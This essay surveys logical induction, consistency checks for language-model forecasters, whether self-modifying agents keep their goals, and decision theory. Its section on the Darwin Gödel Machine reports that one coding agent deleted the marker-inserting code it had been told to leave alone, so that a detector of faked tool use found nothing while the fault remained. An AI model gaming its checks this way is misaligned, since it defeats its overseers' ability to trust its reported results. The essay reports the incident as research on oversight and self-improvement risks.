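If any trader could gain without limit, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and so would also gain without limit. But the algorithm sets its prices to keep the firm's total gains below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

Machine learning researchers will recognise part of this design, since many practical systems combine the forecasts of several models and give more weight to those that have done well. Unlike these models, the traders need not forecast anything. One trader might only compare the prices of a statement and its double negation, buy the cheaper and sell the other, and so correct the market without estimating whether the statement is true.

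### What a logical inductor learns

Nearly all the results about logical inductors are proved by showing that an efficient trader could profit if the prices lacked some good property. For example, the price of every statement settles to a limit, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent by a similar argument, so theorems end up with probability 1 and their negations with probability 0.

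Coherence in the limit is easy for provable statements, since one could just wait for each proof. The more impressive results are about speed. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the *n*-th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. The inductor will come to expect an output of 0, 1 or 2 for each new input long before anyone could run the program on it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, could reasonably trust the next one.

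Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select far-off digits of π among which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. The price of a share that pays $1 if a given far-off digit is 7 then approaches 10 cents, as it should. If the price kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time, win on about one share in ten, and make 2 cents a share on average.

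A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements to which it assigns 80% probability turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors are calibrated on any sequence of decidable statements in which the proportion of true statements converges. They also explain why calibration can't be guaranteed for every sequence. For example, a sequence might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on, where the statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. The right probability for each statement is 50%, but after any large block the forecaster's record will look badly calibrated. The guarantee holds again if the forecaster learns the outcomes of its earlier forecasts before making the next one.

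A logical inductor also forms accurate beliefs about itself. If a sequence of statements each amount to "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents", their prices approach 80 cents and stay so close to it that no efficient trader can tell on which side they will fall. The inductor trusts its later beliefs as well. Very roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p,$$

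so if it supposes that it will later give φ more than 95%, it already gives φ at least about 95% on that supposition. Systems that rely on formal proof cannot trust themselves so freely, because of Löb's theorem.

### Guarantees only in the limit

None of these results applies to a particular statement on a particular day. One could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because exploitation depends on what happens in the long run. The theory therefore does not answer the question about Zhang's proof. It describes a procedure that will eventually assign the twin prime conjecture a reasonable probability, but it does not specify that probability or when the procedure will reach it.

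Better mathematics cannot fully fix this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, the time after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents. With such a function, one could decide whether any given statement has a proof by waiting that long and concluding that there is none if the price is still too low. No program can decide this for every statement of arithmetic.

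The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. It finds its prices by trying lists of fractions one after another, against a mixture of traders that grows every day. Users cannot direct it to a particular question, because it cannot choose which facts are worth working out. "Logical Induction" acknowledges these limits and says that logical inductors were not intended for practical use. It compares them to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction, whose basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is common in practical statistics. The paper suggests that a small market of very simple traders, with prices found by standard approximation methods, might handle logical uncertainty well in some narrow domain, but it does not test this.

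Some other desirable properties cannot be combined. Ideally, a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true general law would become certain of it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that have this property, leave unsettled statements open, and are even weakly coherent. Logical inductors give up certainty about general laws.

### Related work in logic and theoretical computer science

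Logicians had tried to model limited reasoners long before MIRI did. In the standard logic of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, a person knows whatever is true in every situation consistent with their information, and so knows every theorem. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1987 that a person explicitly believes a statement only if they are also aware of it, so they need not believe every theorem. Their proposal describes which statements a limited reasoner may fail to believe, but not how probable an unproved statement should seem. In 2013 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that any account of such probabilities must consider how hard things are to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this argument as an inspiration for limiting their traders to efficient strategies.

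Other computer scientists reached similar definitions while studying predictions about people. Under outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, a predictor is good enough if no efficient test can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using its probabilities. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues presented at ICML in 2018, requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group of cases that an efficient procedure can pick out. A logical inductor satisfies a comparable condition in the limit. Where the frequency of truth converges, no efficient method can find a predictable bias in its probabilities. So an idea closely related to one of the theory's central ideas did appear at a large machine learning conference, though it concerned ordinary events rather than theorems and came with an algorithm that works on finite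 data.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, has taken a different approach to estimating unproved quantities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the informal arguments mathematicians already use. The main rule in these arguments is to treat two things as independent until there is a reason to think they are connected.

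The standard estimate of how common twin primes are shows how this works. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if *n* is a prime of this size, *n* + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1.05%. A random number is divisible by 3 a third of the time, but *n* + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time when *n* is a large prime, which lowers the estimate to 0.79%. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the remaining primes bring it to about 0.69%, which is close to the frequency found by counting. None of these steps is a proof, and each new argument can raise or lower the estimate.

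Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a reasonable estimate. They list coherence conditions it should satisfy. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues this work and notes that few others have tried to formalise the rules of heuristic arguments, although number theorists use such arguments all the time.

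Heuristic estimators would have a clear advantage over logical inductors because their answers would depend on arguments that a person can read and challenge. An inductor's price results from the trades of very many traders and has no explanation attached. But logical inductors have been proved to exist, whereas in 2022 Christiano and colleagues left open whether a suitable heuristic estimator exists.

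### Scoring language models by the bets they allow

Machine learning researchers usually start with a model that already gives probabilities and measure how good those probabilities are. This is difficult when the answers won't be known for years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024; published at ICLR 2025) avoids this problem by asking a model several logically related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If a model gives one candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and everybody else together 70%, the probabilities add up to 120%, so the forecast is flawed whoever wins.

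They measure the fault in money. They treat the model's probabilities as prices from an automated market maker and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could lock in whatever happens. If the model gives an event probability *p* and gives its negation *q*, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

This is zero when *p* and *q* sum to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about one cent on a market with a $1 subsidy, and Paleka and colleagues count one cent or more as a failure. In the election example it is about four cents. An error of the same size allows a larger profit when the answers are near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of nearly six cents.

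The study covered ten kinds of logical relationship and eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Some questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended. Most models answered 500 groups of related questions for each relationship. Because the outcomes were known by the time of the analysis, Paleka and colleagues could also compare inconsistency with forecasting error. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table gives results for five of the ten relationships. In the last two columns, the first figure is for questions from forecasting sites and the second for questions from news articles.

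| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation of inconsistency with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P* and not-*P* sum to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question, reworded, gets the same answer | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | If *P* implies *Q*, *P* is no more probable than *Q* | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And–or | *P* plus *Q* equals "*P* or *Q*" plus "*P* and *Q*" | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
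| Conditional | *P* times "*Q* given *P*" equals "*P* and *Q*" | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

The failure rates are high for such simple relationships, but o1-mini dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models. Models that handled conditional probabilities consistently also tended to forecast well, so this check could help to rank forecasters before anyone knows the answers. Consistency on negation predicted accuracy much less well, and on news questions the more consistent models tended to forecast worse. Few models were tested, and part of any correlation arises because better models do better at most things, but general ability does not seem to explain all of it. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with forecasting error at only 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

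Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent. Their program asked the model several related questions, found the nearest set of probabilities that gave a bettor no guaranteed profit, and returned the corrected answer. The model became more consistent on the relationships they corrected for, but not reliably on the others. Its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. One reason is that a forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly by answering 50% to everything.

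### Forecasting which conjectures a model can solve

A more recent study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to addressing uncertainty about mathematics itself. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. They told it to choose problems that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give its probability of success for each. They later removed eight that somebody had already solved and five without a sound formulation, which left 87.

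The model's average forecast was 62%, so it should have settled about 54 of the conjectures. It settled nine, or 10%, and the researchers confirmed these results with the proof checker Lean. Its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, or the roughly 0.09 by answering 10% every time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof.

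The model was much better at ranking the problems than at assigning them probabilities. It solved 2 of the 42 conjectures it rated below 60%, but 3 of the 8 it rated between 80% and 89%. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to judge how likely an attempt is to succeed. These figures may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics, because the model chose the problems itself and solved only nine.

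The forecasts concern the model's own success rather than the truth of the conjectures. Someone can be 95% sure that a conjecture is true and still give themselves a 1% chance of proving it. But whether a particular search will find a proof is largely a question about what a computation will output, which is the kind of question logical inductors address. The strongest calibration results for logical inductors require feedback between one forecast and the next, and the model gave its forecasts before it could learn how its attempts would turn out. A logical inductor that made its first 87 forecasts without this feedback would have no guarantee of doing better than the model did.

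### What the theory adds to the tests

Paleka and colleagues took their market from Robin Hanson's work in economics and the Dutch book from philosophy, while Khaitan and colleagues used standard calibration statistics. Neither group cites *Logical Induction*, and both obtained useful measurements without any theory of logical uncertainty.

The theory offers a standard for cases where full coherence is unrealistic. Suppose a model gives 60% to each of two conjectures, and the only proof that they contradict each other is a thousand pages long. A simple arbitrage score would count this as an error, but nobody could have avoided it without finding the proof. A better test is whether a bettor with modest computing power could have noticed the contradiction. This makes no difference to the ten checks in the ICLR paper, because anyone can see how the questions are related from their wording. It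 would matter for a similar test on research mathematics, where most of the relationships are hard to discover.

The theory also treats consistency and accuracy as parts of one requirement. A forecaster who always answers 50% is safe from a trader who compares a statement with its negation, but not from one who notices that only a tenth of the statements in some easily recognised class are true. Training a model only to avoid arbitrage would not protect it from the second trader. Machine learning researchers already guard against this by scoring accuracy separately, so here the theory explains a sensible practice more than it changes it. The theory does not predict how closely consistency and accuracy are correlated in an actual model, so researchers need measurements like those of Paleka and colleagues.

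A direct test would be to ask models how likely conjectures are to be true, and the material for it now exists. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown et al., 2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's models. The models proposed proofs for 55 and counterexamples for 70, and 84% of these answers passed a review by a fresh copy of the same model. Anyone who assumes that published conjectures are nearly always true might therefore be badly calibrated, although some of the counterexamples only exploited a forgotten condition, for example by using a graph with a single point. The models returned a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved" rather than a probability. To test calibration, researchers would have to record a probability before each attempt, then have experts or a proof checker confirm that the answer is correct and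 that it settles the intended conjecture.

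## Whether a system that rewrites itself keeps its goals

A program that can rewrite itself can also rewrite the part that sets its goals. Developers can test only the version they have, and their tests are evidence about a replacement it builds only if the relevant properties carry over. They would carry over if the system were reflectively stable, meaning that it would leave its own goals and way of reasoning unchanged. Agent foundations researchers have tried to prove that some idealised agent has this property. Machine learning researchers have meanwhile built programs that rewrite themselves, and they check the results with benchmarks.

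### Why an agent would normally keep its goals

Suppose a delivery robot could install an update that made it care about scenery instead of prompt delivery. It would judge the update by its current utility function, which gives scenery no value. The updated robot would take a scenic route and arrive late, so the update scores badly and the robot declines it. The argument assumes only that the robot can roughly foresee what its updated version would do and that it evaluates updates like any other action. The robot need not be attached to its identity or afraid of change.

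There are exceptions. A robot whose goal is to do whatever its owner currently wants will readily accept new instructions, although its underlying goal stays the same. Other agents may also reward a change of goals. If the owner of the only bridge lets only those who love scenery cross, the robot might deliver more parcels by coming to love scenery. Similarly, an agent that would never carry out a threat when doing so would harm its own goals can gain by becoming willing to do so.

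*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) excludes some of these cases by assuming that the world is "fair", meaning that it responds to what an agent does and not to how the agent thinks. A world that punished programs for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an unfair world could punish every agent that kept its goals.

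The argument also applies only to what is part of the goal. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, an agent designed to avoid extreme plans. It picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of a collection of plans that people trust, instead of choosing the plan with the highest score. If the scores of the trusted plans are wrong by *c* on average, the agent overrates its chosen plan by at most 100*c* on average. But this restraint is part of the agent's method rather than its goal, so the agent has no particular reason to build a successor that shares it.

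### The obstacle for agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* looks at an agent simple enough to analyse exactly. The agent has a goal *G* and a formal theory *T*, such as Peano arithmetic with added axioms about its surroundings. It takes an action only if *T* proves that the action achieves *G*. This agent, the parent, is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

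The parent cannot check the successor's actions in advance. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but not each step along the way. The parent needs a general argument, and the obvious one is short. If the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves that *b* achieves *G*. Whatever *T* proves is true, so *b* achieves *G*. To use this argument, the parent must be able to prove in *T*, for every action *b*,

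$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G),$$

where □*X* means "*T* proves *X*". This looks harmless, since anybody who relies on *T* presumably thinks its theorems are true. But Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves □*S* → *S* for some statement *S*, then *T* already proves *S* itself. The parent could therefore trust the successor's proofs only about actions it had already approved on its own. A theory that proved □*S* → *S* for every *S* would also prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

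The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *S*". Gödel showed how to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic, so *T* proves that *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *S*. The proof also relies on *T* being able to check and combine its own proofs. Suppose that *T* proves □*S* → *S*.

1. *T* can reason that if *L* is provable, then □*L* → *S* is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
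2. If *L* is provable, *T* can also prove that it is, so □*L* is provable.
3. Combining these proofs gives a proof of *S*. *T* has now shown that □*L* → □*S*.
4. With the assumption □*S* → *S*, it follows that □*L* → *S*.
5. But that is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*. It can therefore prove □*L*, and step 4 then gives *S*.

If *T* is sound, the successor's actions still all achieve *G*. An outside observer can see that they do, but the parent cannot prove it with the theory it has.

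### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus axioms stating that everything *T*₀ proves is true, an agent that uses *T*₁ can trust one that uses *T*₀. A stack of a hundred such theories allows a hundred generations, but each theory is weaker than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving. Benja Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent, so the agent need never run out of theories. The construction depends on a claim about set theory that none of these theories can settle, and the successors still get weaker.

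Parametric polymorphism, another technique in *Tiling Agents*, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with the rule that, if κ is greater than zero,

$$\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

Suppose the goal is that nothing breaks during the next κ steps. The successor starts one step after the parent and acts only if it can prove that nothing will break for κ steps from then. From the successor's proof, the parent may infer only that nothing will break for κ − 1 of those steps, but together with the step that has already passed, these cover the κ steps the parent needs. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the rule goes from a proof about κ to a conclusion about κ − 1. The guarantee covers only a finite, unspecified period, so the technique works better for goals that one can count down, such as avoiding accidents,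 than for open-ended ones.

Fallenstein and Kumar turned a related idea into working software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, one of the papers that academics reviewed for a funder in 2016. HOL is a higher-order logic that proof assistants use to check mathematics. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. This lets HOL construct a model of itself. Anything HOL proves is true in the model, and the software produces a proof that the statement means the same outside the model as inside. A system that replaces itself repeatedly needs an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. The trust therefore rests on assumptions stronger than the logic whose proofs the system accepts, as in the stack of theories.

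If an agent trusts its successors completely without any such argument, the result is the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day, and puts it off whenever it is sure that its future self will press it. Tomorrow's agent will also wait only if it is sure that someone will press the button later. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's judgment, concludes that the button will get pressed, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

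Probabilistic reasoning offers a more promising way around the problem. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. The theorem's proof combines several steps without losing any certainty, whereas two premises that are each 99% probable may support a conclusion that is only 98% probable. An agent can therefore be highly confident in its own reasoning without contradiction, as logical inductors are. But Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent would keep its goals and reasoning unchanged.

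### What agents that maximise expected utility can prove

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give some theorems of this kind. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no incentive to change it later. They study updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Agents that follow more common decision theories sometimes wish they had committed themselves earlier, so they have a reason to rewrite themselves.

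One version of the theory chooses a complete policy at the outset, with a response to every possible observation. For any policy π that involves self-modification, there is a policy eff(π) that behaves identically from the outside but never edits itself. In a fair world, both must have the same expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}(u \mid \mathrm{eff}(\pi))$$

The agent therefore never gains an advantage by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later self.

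A more realistic agent chooses each action when the time comes, but its separate choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it should choose red now, and it ends up with $5. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

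Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind has no incentive to modify itself if it meets several conditions. Its separate choices must be coordinated, and it must know that its later choices will follow the same rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will pick. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

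That last condition nearly defeats the purpose, since the agent was supposed to trust a later self whose choices it could not foresee. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the estimate to be wrong by some amount ε. The error does not grow in the final result, so self-modification can look better than leaving things alone by at most ε. But the agent becomes fully stable only if ε shrinks to zero for every available self-modification as the agent learns. The follow-up does not show that any particular learner achieves this.

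### Whether reasoners that never prove anything are affected

A critic can fairly object that Löb's theorem constrains proof-based agents, which nobody is building. People trust their future judgment without a proof, and neural networks do not require one either. Demski and Garrabrant note that the positive results for proof-based agents cover only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as accepting any plan above some threshold.

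One reply is that informal judgment may be good enough for a person who makes a few big decisions a year, but a program might revise itself millions of times. If each revision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the program's goals, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a million revisions will corrupt them. On this view, only something close to proof gives enough confidence. But the calculation assumes that no later version notices and repairs the damage. Engineers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping the most important parts of the system fixed.

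Self-reference also causes problems in probabilistic reasoning. Like the market statement about its own price, a statement that is true exactly when an agent assigns it a probability below 50% has no consistent probability if the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a probabilistic reasoner can avoid such contradictions if it can be slightly imprecise about its own probabilities. Their system is not computationally feasible, and *Understanding Trust* ignores the difficulty in its theorems by assuming the agent can calculate expectations about its own expectations.

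I think the critic is right about Löb's theorem itself, which matters much less once an agent can settle for high probability.

The remaining question is how an agent can have good reasons to trust a reasoner whose conclusions it cannot predict. Developers who let a model write its successor's code face the same question, even if neither they nor the model proves theorems.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

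In machine learning, work on self-rewriting programs usually starts from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It runs a problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs, and it rewrites its own code only when it finds a proof that the rewrite increases expected utility. A rewrite can also replace the proof search. To show that its later rewrites would also be good, the machine would have to rely on its own future proofs, and Löb's theorem applies to that kind of reasoning. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived.

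Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine* for a more mundane reason. Nobody can prove, for instance, that an extra tool would help a coding agent, because the effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead test each change on programming benchmarks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which catalogues such systems, lists *Darwin Gödel Machine* at ICLR 2026, so a descendant of the Gödel machine has reached one of the central machine learning venues.

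The process starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. This agent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping weaker agents helped, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

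After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the original. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original program solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. When the experimenters used the same unchanged agent to write every modification, the gains soon tapered off. Newer models score far higher than any of these agents, so the experiment's method is more interesting than its scores.

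### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use the same process to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a made-up command and its result as ordinary text, including a report that all the software tests had passed, without running anything.

To detect imitated tool use, Zhang and colleagues had the program insert markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents could score up to 2 points, and the researchers hid the scoring code from them. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, through a series of changes that included filtering invented results out of the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave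 the markers alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring code.

In a Gödel machine, every proof refers to the utility function. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal is in the scoring and selection code, which the agents cannot edit. This avoids the problem of self-trust, because that fixed code approves every successor and no agent has to decide whether its offspring should share its aims. But the code preserves only what it measures, and here its measurement depended on markers that the agents could remove. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make misalignment worse with each generation. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can halt the rest.

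### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Later systems let the agents rewrite more. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure analyses an agent's failures and drafts the instruction for the next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the procedure that makes the modifications into the same editable program as everything else. They ran the system five times on each set of tasks, and the table gives the median scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for the original system come from its own paper.

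| System | Task | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 0.142 | 0.307 |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Hyperagents | Predicting which papers conferences accepted | 0.000 | 0.710 |
| Hyperagents | Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

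The jump from zero on paper review is partly an artefact, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand reached 0.590, and its difference from 0.710 was not statistically significant. More strikingly, some improvements carried over to new subjects. Agents that evolved on paper review and robotics built themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, and were then much better than the original agent at producing agents that grade mathematics. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

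The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to the original theory. It rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform rather than by its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the rating from the descendants it has tested. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

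### When AI systems help to build their successors

None of these experiments tests whether a model's values persist, because the language model inside the agent never changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested that agents could rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later work because training is expensive. A direct test would let a model train or design its successor and then compare how the two behave on questions of value, including questions the designers had not thought to check.

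AI companies already use AI in work of this kind. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the difference. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents could complete without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Neither figure measures whether the resulting models share the values of the models that helped make them.

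A system that understood the danger of losing control of a more capable successor might refuse to build one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives an economic model of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. To gain power, the machine would have to create another AI that specialises in gaining power, and it would then face the same control problem that people face with AI. Under some designs, it therefore does not create the other AI. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on the order in which a system acquires three abilities. If the system can recognise the risk of improving itself before it can align an improved version, it has a reason to wait. Salib argues that safe orderings are much more likely than dangerous ones.

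This restraint would protect people less than it appears to. A system that learns to align successors with its own goals will stop holding back, whether or not those goals are good for anybody else. Simple goals are probably the easiest to pass on, so a paperclip maker might reach that point sooner than a system with something like human values. A system can also become more powerful just by running on more processors, which need not change its goals.

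Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a different difficulty in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a forthcoming article. A system that had improved itself far beyond human understanding might still seek people's opinions of its decisions, but people might understand too little to give useful ones. A passage Conitzer quotes in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can choose between dinner and a walk, but it has no idea what the choice of country involves.

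Keeping the original goals perfectly stable would not solve this, because they may be too crude for a much more capable system. Conitzer also imagines humans whom ants have aligned with ants' interests. These humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans do not know whether to respond, and they carry on with their tasks.

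## Decision theory for agents that can be copied or predicted

Besides having to judge in advance any successor it builds, a system faces a different difficulty when others can predict its own decisions. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. The puzzle fits programs better than people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will decide.

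### Newcomb's problem and the game against a copy

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. Whichever choice the agent makes, the predictor had probability *p* of predicting it correctly, and the agent knows all this.

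Suppose the agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. The expected values are then

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad EU(\text{both}) = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).$$

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy *p* satisfies 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. This threshold is barely above chance because the possible prize is a thousand times the certain one. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

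But the million is already in the box or it isn't. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, and its choice cannot change that, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between maximising expected utility and dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that is better however the world turns out to be. Two-boxing, the choice that dominance recommends, was the most popular answer among philosophers in a 2020 survey, at about 39%. The survey is cited in *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post about language models' answers to such puzzles.

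The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is also a Newcomb problem. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to pay one point so that the other receives two. Each gains one point if both pay and nothing if both refuse. Refusing always saves a point, just as taking the transparent box always adds $1,000, but if one program refuses, its copy will probably refuse too.

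### What each theory holds fixed

The two calculations for Newcomb's problem come from evidential and causal decision theory. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third approach, functional decision theory. All three use expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to put into the formula:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Evidential:}\quad & \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w)\\
\text{Causal:}\quad & \sum_w P(w \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,U(w)\\
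\text{Functional:}\quad & \sum_w P(w \mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a))\,U(w)
\end{aligned}
$$

An evidential agent evaluates an action *a* by supposing it has learned that it took *a*. It holds fixed only what it already knows and lets everything correlated with the action change, including the prediction. A causal agent instead evaluates do(*a*), which sets the action directly and changes only what the action physically causes, so the contents of the opaque box and the copy's move stay fixed.

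An agent using functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure *F* gave a different output on the input *x* it received. That output would change wherever the procedure runs, including inside a copy or a predictor's simulation, and so would anything that depends on it. Everything else would stay fixed, even if it is correlated with the action.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
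|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
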